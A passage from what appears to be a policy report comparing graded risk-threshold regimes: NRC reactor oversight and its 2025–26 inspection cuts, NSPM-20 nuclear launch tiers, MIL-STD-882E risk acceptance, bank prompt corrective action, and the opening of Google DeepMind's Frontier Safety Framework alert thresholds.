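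TVA appealed the finding on 8 June. The NRC upheld it in August in its *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), ten months after the valve failed.

The red finding put the unit in column 4. An NRC spokesman expected more than 12 inspectors to spend several weeks at the plant, which already had two resident inspectors. Twelve people working three 40-hour weeks would spend 1,440 hours on site, compared with about 2,000 hours of routine inspection a year at a typical site. The actual inspection ran in several phases over two years and covered much more than the valve. An NRC official told the trade magazine Engineering News-Record that the citation was "just short of ordering a plant shutdown" (*NRC will rule by month's end on TVA nuclear plant's safety status*).

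In August 2013 the NRC sent TVA a letter confirming ten actions that TVA had promised to complete by 30 November. The agency would reconsider its extra oversight only after they were complete, as Occupational Health & Safety's *TVA Agrees to Browns Ferry Corrective Actions* (2013) reports. TVA therefore faced about two and a half years of close attention after the finding became final. By early 2017 the unit was in column 2, according to the matrix on the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* page.

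Crossing the highest numerical threshold in the system did not close the plant, but it had consequences that TVA could not avoid by promising to do better, because NRC staff decided which inspections to run and when TVA had done enough. TVA paid for much of this oversight, since the NRC bills plants for inspection time. A company whose threshold requires only a notice to its own board faces no comparable consequences.

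The case also shows a limit of the method, which is that a graded response can begin only when somebody notices the fault. The NRC concluded that Unit 1 had been in violation from 13 March 2009 until the valve failed about 19 months later. Neither TVA's tests nor the routine inspections had revealed the problem in that time.

### Whether the system works

US plants have become safer by several measures since the NRC adopted the process. King reports that the yearly number of "accident sequence precursors", which are events or faults that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have been about half as frequent as in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. From 2015 onwards, findings worse than green were about 70% less frequent than before.

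These figures are better evidence that the plants improved than that the oversight process caused the improvement. King credits equipment changes and better maintenance, and part of the fall in findings came from the NRC revising its security criteria. All US reactors joined the process at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The shutdown count is the most trustworthy measure because it hardly depends on an inspector's opinion.

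Inspectors' judgment matters most at the bottom of the scale. The NRC's four regions recorded different numbers of green findings, and the gap peaked in 2013, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the regional differences. The NRC retrained its inspectors in 2015, and the gap narrowed. Even so, surveys and evaluations up to 2023 continued to include questions about how inspectors decide that a problem is "more than minor" and so belongs in a report on the public record.

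The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, rates the process above its predecessor in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, partly because it checks more areas more often. In its review of the first decade, however, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) did not consider either system effective, because reactors were "loitering" in the poorer columns. Its example of success was the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. All three units spent more than four years of that decade outside column 1, but the group thought the indicators and findings had worked because they signalled the decline.

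The two judgements can both be right. A colour is good at bringing inspectors to a plant, but inspectors do not repair equipment or change how managers run maintenance. The matrix allows an operator that responds slowly to stay in a poor column for years while still generating electricity. A rule that closed plants faster would put more pressure on operators but would also lead to longer disputes. TVA fought for months even over a finding that did not threaten to close a plant.

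The NRC also assesses its own performance. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports green ratings on 12 of 17 measures and red ratings on three, including completion of routine inspections. The memorandum attributes the red ratings to the government shutdown in late 2025. The measures mainly track whether the NRC did the work it had planned, not whether its inspections caught what they should have.

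### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to look for improvements in its inspections. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to revise its oversight process "to reduce unnecessary burdens". From 1 July 2025 inspectors aimed for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of an average number. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved much larger changes, set out in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

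The colours and the columns remain. The reduction falls on the routine inspections that every plant receives, and King gives these yearly hours per site:

| Subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem-solving, indicators and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
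| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The security figures depended on a companion proposal, which the commissioners also approved. The NRC has run mock attacks on power plants since 1991 to test their guards. Plant operators will now conduct these exercises while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

NRC staff had some evidence that certain inspections added little. Over ten years, inspectors had recorded 972 findings under the procedure that checks how plants identify and fix their own problems. Twelve of these were white, and the team that visited every two years had found none of them. The NRC abolished the regular team visits and gave the work to inspectors who are already on site. It also dropped its separate procedure for inspecting plant modifications and moved the important parts into other procedures. This change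 matters because operators decide for themselves, under 10 CFR 50.59, whether most modifications need approval.

A less visible change makes it harder to record a green finding. Inspectors will generally need to show that a problem had an actual effect, such as a shutdown or a safety system that could not do its job. A problem that might make equipment unreliable later will count as minor. The operator must still correct it, but King expects fewer green findings in public reports. The Browns Ferry valve would still qualify because it failed when operators tried to use it, but earlier signs of poor maintenance might not. At least one NRC official formally disagreed with the new screening test, but the agency has kept the dissent confidential.

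King acknowledges that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults and take longer to spot the early signs of decline. The cuts will probably also shrink the regional offices, which have traditionally supplied the people for extra inspections. King proposes using resident inspectors as a reserve. A red finding in the matrix is much less useful if the NRC cannot assemble a dozen experienced inspectors to follow it up. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks".

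Senior officials normally review the plants with the worst results at an annual meeting, then report to the commissioners at a public meeting. The Commission agreed to suspend both meetings for 2024 and 2025 while it carried out the reforms, according to Aird.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the cuts as a way to "right-size" oversight in a press release (NRC, 2026). The CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an unnamed NRC employee who said inspectors had made "significant safety findings" that the plants had missed. In the same report, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane warned about political influence on the regulator and pointed to Japan, where self-inspections had overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima meltdown.

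The better record of US plants is a reasonable argument for inspecting them less, but it cannot show how much less, and King concedes that no exact relationship between inspection hours and performance is available. Future results will also be hard to interpret, since fewer findings worse than green after the cuts could mean that plants have improved or that inspectors are missing problems. The NRC plans to review the changes by December 2028 and will learn most from measures that do not depend on inspection, such as emergency shutdowns.

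Other reforms give numbers a larger role in the rules. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. Risk assessment mostly supplements the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies (Campbell, 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). In July the NRC proposed to drop the requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which is similar to the British ALARP rule, and replace it with graded duties that begin at defined doses. An operator below the lowest threshold would no longer have a standing obligation to keep reducing exposure. On 18 September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a letter to Nieh that singled out this proposal and asked whether the agency had evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety.

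## US space launches and weapons programmes: the size of the risk decides who signs

A higher risk estimate mostly brings more inspectors to a US nuclear plant, but for nuclear material in space and for weapons, it means a more senior official must sign off. National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20), which President Trump signed in August 2019, sets this requirement for spacecraft. The military standard MIL-STD-882E and a related Defense Department instruction set it for military equipment. These rules forbid little, since an official of the right rank can accept even a high risk and is then answerable for it.

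### Three tiers for nuclear launches

Some spacecraft get heat or electricity from decaying radioactive material, and several planned ones will carry reactors. An explosion at launch or an unplanned re-entry could expose people on the ground to radiation. The government formalised its process for approving such launches in a 1977 presidential directive, according to IDA, a non-profit research institute. The White House memorandum *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20) replaced that process with three tiers, which it defines as follows for government missions.

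| Tier | What puts a launch in the tier | Interagency board review | Who authorises the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive sources of up to 100,000 times the A2 value | Not required | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | Larger sources; or a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes someone to 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium | Required | Head of the sponsoring agency, who must consider the review |
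| III | A chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes someone to more than 25 rem; or a reactor that runs on any other fuel | Required | The President or, for civilian missions, the President's science office |

The International Atomic Energy Agency's transport regulations set an A2 value for each radioactive substance, which is lower for more hazardous substances. A rem is a unit of radiation dose; an average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year. Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20% uranium-235. Reactors that use any other fuel go into Tier III because of concern about nuclear proliferation, however safe the launch.

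If an agency wants to launch a small radioactive heater, well under the limit of 100,000 times A2, the estimated chance and size of an exposure determine the tier.

| Estimated accident | Tier | Who reviews | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000,000 chance of 10 rem | I | The agency's own peer reviewers | Agency head |
| 1 in 500,000 chance of 10 rem | II | The interagency board as well | Agency head |
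| 1 in 500,000 chance of 30 rem | III | The interagency board as well | Science office director or President |

A chance of 1 in 500,000 is twice the trigger of 1 in 1,000,000, so the board reviews the analysis whether the dose is 10 rem or 30 rem. At 10 rem the agency head still signs, but at 30 rem the decision goes to the White House.

NSPM-20 also has safety guidelines, which are much looser than the triggers. Planners should try to keep the chance of a 5 to 25 rem exposure at or below 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a larger exposure at or below 1 in 100,000. Both of the 1 in 500,000 accidents in the table easily meet these guidelines. Extra review begins at a hundredth of the guideline risk for the lower dose, and White House approval is required from a tenth of the guideline risk for the higher dose. A launch that exceeded either guideline would need at least the board's review, but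 the memorandum would not prohibit it.

The tiers depend on the dose to the most exposed person, not on how many people an accident would affect. An accident that gives one person 10 rem belongs in the same tier as an equally likely one that gives 10,000 people 10 rem each. The summary of the safety analysis should state how many people might receive more than 5 rem, so the signatory should still learn the difference.

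### What the board can and cannot do

The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board has members from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation and, where appropriate, the NRC. It starts work after the conceptual design, when planners can still fix a gap in the analysis without delaying the launch. It judges the quality of the analysis but does not produce its own. The board has no veto. It reports to the head of the sponsoring agency, who also authorises the launch in Tier II.

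The sponsoring agency is responsible for the estimate that determines the tier. For a small source, an estimate just under 1 in 1,000,000 avoids review by the board, the outside body most likely to find a mistake in the estimate. NSPM-20 does not specify whether the median or the average estimate counts, and this can determine the tier when the uncertainty is wide. The limits on quantity and fuel are harder to dispute because reviewers can check them without estimating the probability of an accident. These limits guarantee that the board reviews every government launch with a reactor or a large radioactive source.

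The board is not fully independent. NASA's administrator set it up and arranges its reviews, including those of NASA's own missions. For secret missions, the sponsoring agency can consult the President's national security adviser and then restrict which members take part.

A more senior signatory may also have a stake in the launch. For civilian Tier III missions, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the President's science office, can sign without sending the decision to the President. In April 2026 the White House (2026) put OSTP in charge of coordinating a programme to have a lunar reactor ready for launch by 2030. If that reactor used highly enriched fuel, its launch would fall under Tier III and OSTP's director could authorise it.

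The April document also asks agencies to find "efficiencies" in launch approval, such as relying on one another's safety analyses. This could avoid pointless repetition when the same reactor flies several times, but fewer people might take a fresh look at the analysis. NSPM-20 still appears to be in force as of October 2026, with its tiers unchanged.

Private launches do not require a more senior signature as the risk rises. The Secretary of Transportation, or someone the secretary designates, licenses them in all three tiers. The secretary must consult whichever other agencies seem appropriate about launches in the upper two tiers, and can ask the board for a review.

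### The military risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), gives the armed services a common method for classifying and reducing hazards. Engineers first try to remove a hazard from the design. If they cannot, they rate how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. The most severe category, catastrophic, includes deaths. NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduces the matrix that combines the two ratings:

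| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists a September 2023 revision as the current version. In 2024 a technical working group identified 62 gaps in the standard and considered whether to revise it further, according to NDIA (2024). No newer version appears to have been published.

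The matrix gives a risk level, and the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) states who may accept it.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the users agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who runs purchasing for a service such as the Army, or the defence acquisition executive, who does so for the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
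| Medium or low | The program manager | No |

For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally concur. This permission requirement gives a say to the users, who will face much of the danger.

The 2020 instruction appears to be current, since the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no later edition, but the job titles have changed. In November 2025 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the reorganisation of program executive offices into "portfolio acquisition executives" (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The change took effect in the Air Force on 4 July 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026). The new executives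 there have presumably taken over the authority to accept serious risks.

Officials must accept a risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. The previous edition of the standard defined the risk to be accepted as what remained after engineers had applied or exhausted every safeguard. NDIA notes that the department changed its policy in March 2007 to require acceptance before any exposure. An official must therefore sign before a crew tests a prototype, even if engineers plan to make the design safer later.

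### How a rating can keep a decision at a lower level

For a hazard that could kill someone, who signs depends entirely on the probability rating. An "occasional" hazard goes to the acquisition executive, a "remote" one to the program executive officer and an "improbable" one to the program manager. Changing the rating from "occasional" to "improbable" can therefore move the decision from the head of purchasing for a military service to the manager who has to deliver the weapon. Users lose their right to refuse when the rating changes from "remote" to "improbable".

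Suppose an ejection seat could fire while a mechanic is working in the cockpit, and engineers rate the hazard as catastrophic and occasional. They redesign the seat so that it fires only if two separate parts fail, and then rate the hazard as remote. A less senior official can now sign for the risk, which is fair because the seat is safer. But the engineers might instead claim the same rating after telling mechanics to insert a safety pin. This would be cheaper and might save almost as much paperwork, but a mechanic could forget the pin.

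A local rule at an Air Force test centre limits this second approach. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) assumes that people doing safety-critical work make an error once in every 10 to 1,000 attempts. If a major safeguard depends on human action, analysts at the complex cannot rate the probability below "occasional". The ejection seat with the pin would therefore stay high-risk on the standard's matrix, and the acquisition executive would still have to sign.

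The period that analysts choose can matter as much as the safeguard. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident in each flight-hour:

- in one hour, the chance of an accident is 0.001%;
- over one aircraft's 5,000-hour life, it is about 5%;
- over the lives of 100 such aircraft, it is about 99%.

These figures describe the same fault, but an analyst could call it remote using the first figure and nearly certain using the last. The Arnold rule lets analysts base the probability on hours, events or the equipment's remaining life, but they must state which, so a reviewer can at least see the choice.

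According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, the standard also lets organisations change the categories, using their own definitions or matrix, if they get formal approval under their service's policy. The Arnold complex calls the standard's serious risks "medium" and its medium risks "low". The complex's commander accepts high risks, group or division heads accept those it calls medium, and squadron heads accept the rest. Nobody outside the complex has to agree beforehand, and higher safety offices are told of a high-risk acceptance up to five working days afterwards.

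At Arnold, "medium" refers to a risk that another office would call serious, so an official who sees only the label could easily misjudge it. This difference is not evidence that anyone at Arnold has lowered a rating to avoid scrutiny. The complex runs test facilities, so it has reasons to use a different chain of approval from a weapons programme. It is also stricter about software, for which it treats serious risks as high.

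### What a senior signature adds

An official who oversees many programmes is less attached to any one of them and can often find money or time for a repair when the programme manager cannot. The manager also has a reason to reduce the risk before asking that official to accept it. If the hazard later causes an accident, there is a record of who accepted the risk.

Senior officials usually have less time than programme managers and know less about the equipment. They depend on summaries from people who want approval, and their signature does not show that they examined the evidence. NSPM-20 partly addresses this by requiring the Tier II signatory to consider the board's review. The military instruction's safety paragraph requires the programme's lead engineer to document that the right official has accepted the risk, but does not require that official to give reasons.

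The same instruction provides for review teams that are independent of the programme office and report directly to the acquisition executive. They look for problems that threaten a programme's objectives. A team could notice that engineers had rated a fatal hazard too low, but checking safety ratings is not its stated purpose.

Senior officials may have the same interests as those below them. The program manager, the executive above and the head of purchasing are all responsible for delivering equipment, and the current reforms press them to do so "as quickly as possible", in Lopez's words. The users' representative is outside that chain but may also want the weapon soon. In a space launch, members of the public bear the risk, and the closest they have to a representative is the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a seat on the board. The agency can take part in the review but cannot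 refuse the launch.

It is unclear from either rule how often engineers understate a risk or officials sign without reading the analysis. Nuclear launches are too rare to show a clear pattern, but a large weapons programme may have hundreds of rated hazards. An auditor could check whether an unusual number fall just below the level that needs a more senior signature. The standard requires officials to accept a risk again when accidents or experience in service show that the first rating was wrong. If most of these corrections raise the risk level, programmes are probably rating their hazards too low.

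## US banks: falling capital brings duties, permissions and closure

A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its depositors and other creditors. Losses use up capital first, so depositors and the fund that insures them lose money only after the capital has run out.

In the 1980s US regulators let failing savings institutions stay open, which made the eventual losses much larger. Regulators were also slow to act with ordinary banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases of banks that had difficulty meeting minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision neither rebuilt the capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO thought regulators could and should have taken stronger action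 in 37 cases.

In December 1991 Congress created a system called prompt corrective action, which imposes duties on a bank and its regulator as the bank's capital falls through fixed levels. Congress had seen bank regulators find excuses not to act after a threshold was crossed, as critics of graded responses to AI risk fear people will do. The system therefore limits how long a regulator can wait, which the nuclear and military rules mostly do not.

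### The five categories

Regulators judge a bank by its capital as a percentage of its assets. For three of the four main ratios they weight the assets by risk, so a government bond counts for much less than a business loan. These three ratios differ in what counts as capital:

- common equity is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits;
- tier 1 capital adds some preferred shares;
- total capital also adds limited amounts of items such as subordinated debt, which the bank repays only after its other creditors.

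The fourth, the leverage ratio, divides tier 1 capital by assets without any weighting.

The table gives the levels for national banks from the June 2026 text of *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), a rule of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

| Category | Common equity | Tier 1 | Total capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | 8% or more | 10% or more | 5% or more |
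| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% or more | 6% or more | 8% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | Below 6% | Below 8% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 4% | Below 6% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | – |

A bank falls into the last category, critically undercapitalised, if its tangible equity, which is close to tier 1 capital, is 2% of its total assets or less. The other categories use different ratios, and one low ratio is enough to move a bank down. The largest banks must meet an additional leverage ratio, and some small banks can qualify as well capitalised by meeting a single simplified ratio.

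The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Banks and Banking*, makes some consequences of falling capital automatic and leaves others to the regulator. In the table, FDIC stands for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

| Category | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalised | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised | The regulator may downgrade the bank for unsafe conditions or practices |
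| Undercapitalised | A capital restoration plan, generally within 45 days; limits on growth; permission for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business | The regulator may use any measure on the list for the next category |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Permission for executives' bonuses and pay rises; the regulator must take at least one measure from a list | The regulator chooses the measures, which include a forced sale of shares and the dismissal of directors |
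| Critically undercapitalised | FDIC permission for unusual transactions; a receiver, normally within 90 days | The regulator may do something else if FDIC agrees |

### An invented bank at 7%, 4.2% and 2.8%

A national bank has total assets of $1.3 billion, which count as $1 billion after risk weighting. Its common equity is $70 million, so its common equity ratio is 7%. It also has $10 million of preferred shares and $20 million of subordinated debt, which bring its tier 1 ratio to 8% and its total capital ratio to 10%. The bank is well capitalised and can open branches without special permission under these rules. It could pay its shareholders up to $20 million, but a larger dividend would leave it undercapitalised.

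The bank then loses $28 million on property loans, and its common equity falls to 4.2%. It can't wait for its next quarterly report to reveal this, because it must notify OCC within 15 days of an event that would put it in a lower category. Once OCC has notified the bank that it is undercapitalised, several things follow without any further decision by OCC:

- The bank must stop paying dividends.
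- It has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, with targets for each year. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to a limit.
- Its average assets may not grow from one quarter to the next until OCC has accepted the plan, and then only in line with it.
- If it wants to buy another company or open a branch, it must ask first. OCC can agree only if the bank is carrying out an accepted plan and the expansion would help the plan succeed. (FDIC's board can also approve an expansion.)

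The last rule is a true permission requirement. The OCC may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic and it is likely to succeed. If the bank misses the deadline, submits a plan that the OCC rejects, or fails to carry out an accepted plan, it becomes subject to the rules for the next category down, even if its capital has not fallen further.

Another $14 million of losses takes common equity to 2.8%, which makes the bank significantly undercapitalised. It now needs written approval to pay its senior executives a bonus or raise their pay. The OCC must act, but can choose how. It can make the bank shrink, give up a risky activity or hold a new election for its board. It can also dismiss directors and senior executives who held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised. A dismissed director can ask for reinstatement but has to prove that staying would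 materially strengthen the bank.

The statute also lists measures that the regulator must take unless it determines that they would not serve the law's purpose. These include making the bank sell shares or merge, and limiting the interest it pays on deposits. The limit stops a weak bank from attracting new deposits with high rates and taking big risks with the money.

The bank's tangible equity is now $38 million, or 2.9% of its total assets. A further loss of about $12 million would make it critically undercapitalised. The OCC would then have 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes control of a failed bank and sells it or winds it up. The OCC could take another course only if it documented why that would work better and the FDIC agreed. That decision would expire after 90 days unless the OCC made the case again. The OCC would have to close the bank if it were still critically undercapitalised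 on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first crossed the line. The only exception would be if the bank met a list of strict conditions and the heads of both agencies certified that it was viable.

At this last threshold, a bank no longer benefits if its regulator does nothing. An official who wants to keep the bank open must repeatedly persuade another agency in writing. If the bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must normally review how the regulator supervised the bank and explain the loss.

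### What happened after the 2008 crisis

The system faced few tests before 2007 because few banks failed. More than 300 then failed by the end of 2010, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) traced the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
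|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Open, but still undercapitalised or on FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved or merged, with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open and on neither list | 30 |

All 270 failures caused losses to the fund. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering the three lowest categories. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for banks that had gone through prompt corrective action and 29.1% for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition before failure, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant.

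The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out the benefit from banks that raised new capital in time or held extra capital to stay away from the thresholds. FDIC officials said that banks often hold extra for this reason. Regulators also valued the 90-day rule, which helped state officials close banks despite pressure to keep them open and gave FDIC time to find buyers. FDIC objected that the study's timing heavily influenced its results. GAO replied that such a system matters most in a crisis, which is fair, since the law is meant to limit losses from failing banks.

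The process often had little time to work. Nearly half the failed banks closed after two quarters or less in the undercapitalised range. A bank can take 45 days to write its plan and the regulator another 60 to answer, which together is more than half of two quarters. Of the 270 banks that failed, 108 missed the early steps because they were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when the process first applied to them.

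Regulators usually knew a bank was in trouble well before its capital fell far enough to make action compulsory. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. For banks that failed after June 2009, the share fell to about 22%. At Browns Ferry, by contrast, the graded response started late because nobody had noticed the broken valve.

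### Why capital falls late

Capital is a lagging measure because it falls only when a bank records a loss. Suppose borrowers had already fallen behind on $84 million of loans while the invented bank still reported 7%, and the bank would eventually lose half of that amount, $42 million. If it had recorded the whole loss at once, its common equity would have been 2.8% instead of 7%. Banks have to set aside money for losses they expect, but their managers make the estimates, and managers of a bank close to a threshold have a reason to estimate low.

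Bad loans gave an earlier warning in the crisis. GAO compared banks that later failed with healthy ones:

| Bad loans and repossessed property, as a share of assets | Banks that later failed | Healthy banks |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | 0.72% | 0.52% |
| End of 2007 | 3.18% | 1.00% |
| Mid-2009 | 11.28% | 2.98% |

Only three banks failed in 2007, but by the end of that year the banks that would later fail had three times the share of bad loans that healthy banks had. GAO built a model that combined capital with earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities, unstable funding and the concentration of loans in a few sectors. For early 2008, the model gave banks that would fail without entering the process an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Capital thresholds alone had missed all of these failing banks. The model benefits from hindsight because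 GAO built and tested it on the crisis it was studying, although GAO chose most of the indicators from 1990s research.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 while its reported capital was above the triggers. According to GAO's preliminary review, *Bank Regulation* (2023), it was the 16th largest US bank, and its assets had grown by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% for similar banks. It relied heavily on deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, whose owners have the most reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

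Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's bonds. If investors can buy a new ten-year bond that pays 4%, an existing one that pays 1.5% is worth about 20% less than its face value. US accounting rules let a bank value such a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends to keep the bond until it matures. Suppose a bank's capital is 8% of its assets and half its assets are in these bonds. At market prices it has lost 10% of its assets, which is more than all its capital, but it can still report capital of 8%. The loss becomes real if the bank has to sell the bonds to repay depositors.

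The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, could have acted before the bank's capital fell. The statute lets a regulator downgrade a bank by one category for an unsafe condition, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Regulators can also issue orders and fines under separate powers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco lowered Silicon Valley Bank's rating in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action in August, but had not finished when the bank failed seven months later. If the June downgrade had automatically started a 45-day deadline for submitting a plan, the plan would have been due by mid-August. Nobody can know whether a plan would have saved the bank, but it would have had to respond while it still had time to raise capital.

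Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank and kept its rating even longer. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade the bank until the day before it closed. In March 2023, the FDIC estimated the cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion, most of it from the government's decision to protect uninsured deposits.

### Earlier triggers and the case against them

In 1991, GAO proposed "tripwires" tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress told regulators to set standards for matters other than capital, and originally meant those for earnings and asset quality to be numerical. In 1994, however, it gave regulators considerable freedom over how and when to use the standards, and regulators seldom used them.

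In 2011 GAO asked regulators to consider adding compulsory triggers based on measures other than capital, such as bad loans. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted some change to the system, and 26 of the 28 who rated a trigger based on asset quality thought it would help. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) supports the nonperforming asset coverage ratio, which compares a bank's bad assets with the funds it holds to absorb losses. He argues that depositors could also use it to check a bank's strength.

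The FDIC thought triggers based on anything other than capital appeared to carry a "greater risk of unintended consequences" and needed more study. A measure may suit some banks better than others. For example, a limit on concentrated lending could penalise a farm bank for lending mostly to farmers, which is its normal business. Regulators tried in the 1990s to include concentration in the capital ratios but could not find a reliable enough way to measure it.

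Early triggers also flag more sound banks. Suppose 200 of 8,000 banks will fail within a year, and a trigger flags 160 of them along with 5% of the other 7,800. Of the 550 banks flagged, 390 (71%) would have survived anyway. Forcing all 550 to sell shares would be expensive and might frighten depositors. Examining them more closely and asking for a plan would do much less damage. False alarms are therefore a weaker objection to an early trigger with a mild response, as long as severe responses still depend on stronger evidence.

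Regulators considered triggers based on other measures but added none. In 2013 they instead raised some of the capital levels, including the tier 1 ratio for a well-capitalised bank (from 6% to 8%), and added a common equity ratio. Higher levels start the process sooner when losses reduce capital gradually, but they would not have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where the losses had not yet reduced reported capital. GAO's 2011 recommendation had asked regulators only to consider the triggers, so GAO marked it as implemented, although it still believed that adding them would improve the system.

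After the 2023 failures, GAO asked Congress to consider putting such triggers into law and proposed that the Federal Reserve adopt measurable criteria for when examiners must move from raising concerns to enforcement (Reg Report, *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23*, 2024). FDIC officials said they would change their procedures to require examiners to escalate certain problems, not just consider escalating them. Banking Dive reports that GAO also found the Federal Reserve had never used its authority to issue an enforceable rule on bank governance and risk management, which may have delayed stronger action against Silicon Valley Bank.

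In June 2026, the ratios in the OCC's five categories still measured only capital. The OCC can downgrade a bank that has not corrected a poor rating for management or liquidity, but it does not have to.

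## Google DeepMind: warning thresholds that call for more evaluation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets an alert threshold below each level of capability it considers dangerous, to get warning before a model reaches that level. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response, even if the model is still safe to release.

The approach dates from May 2024, when Google DeepMind (2024) published its first safety framework and promised to test models often enough to be warned before they became dangerous. The current version appears to be *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, which Google (2026) published on 17 April.

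### Alert thresholds, tracked levels and critical levels

The framework's main capability thresholds are its critical capability levels. A model reaches one when its abilities, without safeguards, could create a heightened risk of severe harm. Google traces the main ways a model could lead to such harm and identifies the minimum abilities it would need to do so. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help to add expected harm "at severe scale". Other critical levels cover cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research.

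This resembles the indirect use of risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend. However, Google gives no figure for severe harm, so outsiders cannot check how it derived its levels.

An alert threshold lies somewhat below a critical level. Google sets it using test results, expert judgement and other evidence. Crossing it means that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. A model at a tracked level needs attention for what it can already do, whereas an alert threshold is mainly a warning about later models.

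| Threshold | What Google says it will do |
|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Estimate how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk with internal and external experts "as needed", and form a response plan |
| Tracked level | Apply safeguards, assess the residual risk and get internal approval before an external release |
| Critical level | Do all that a tracked level requires, and support the assessment with a safety case |

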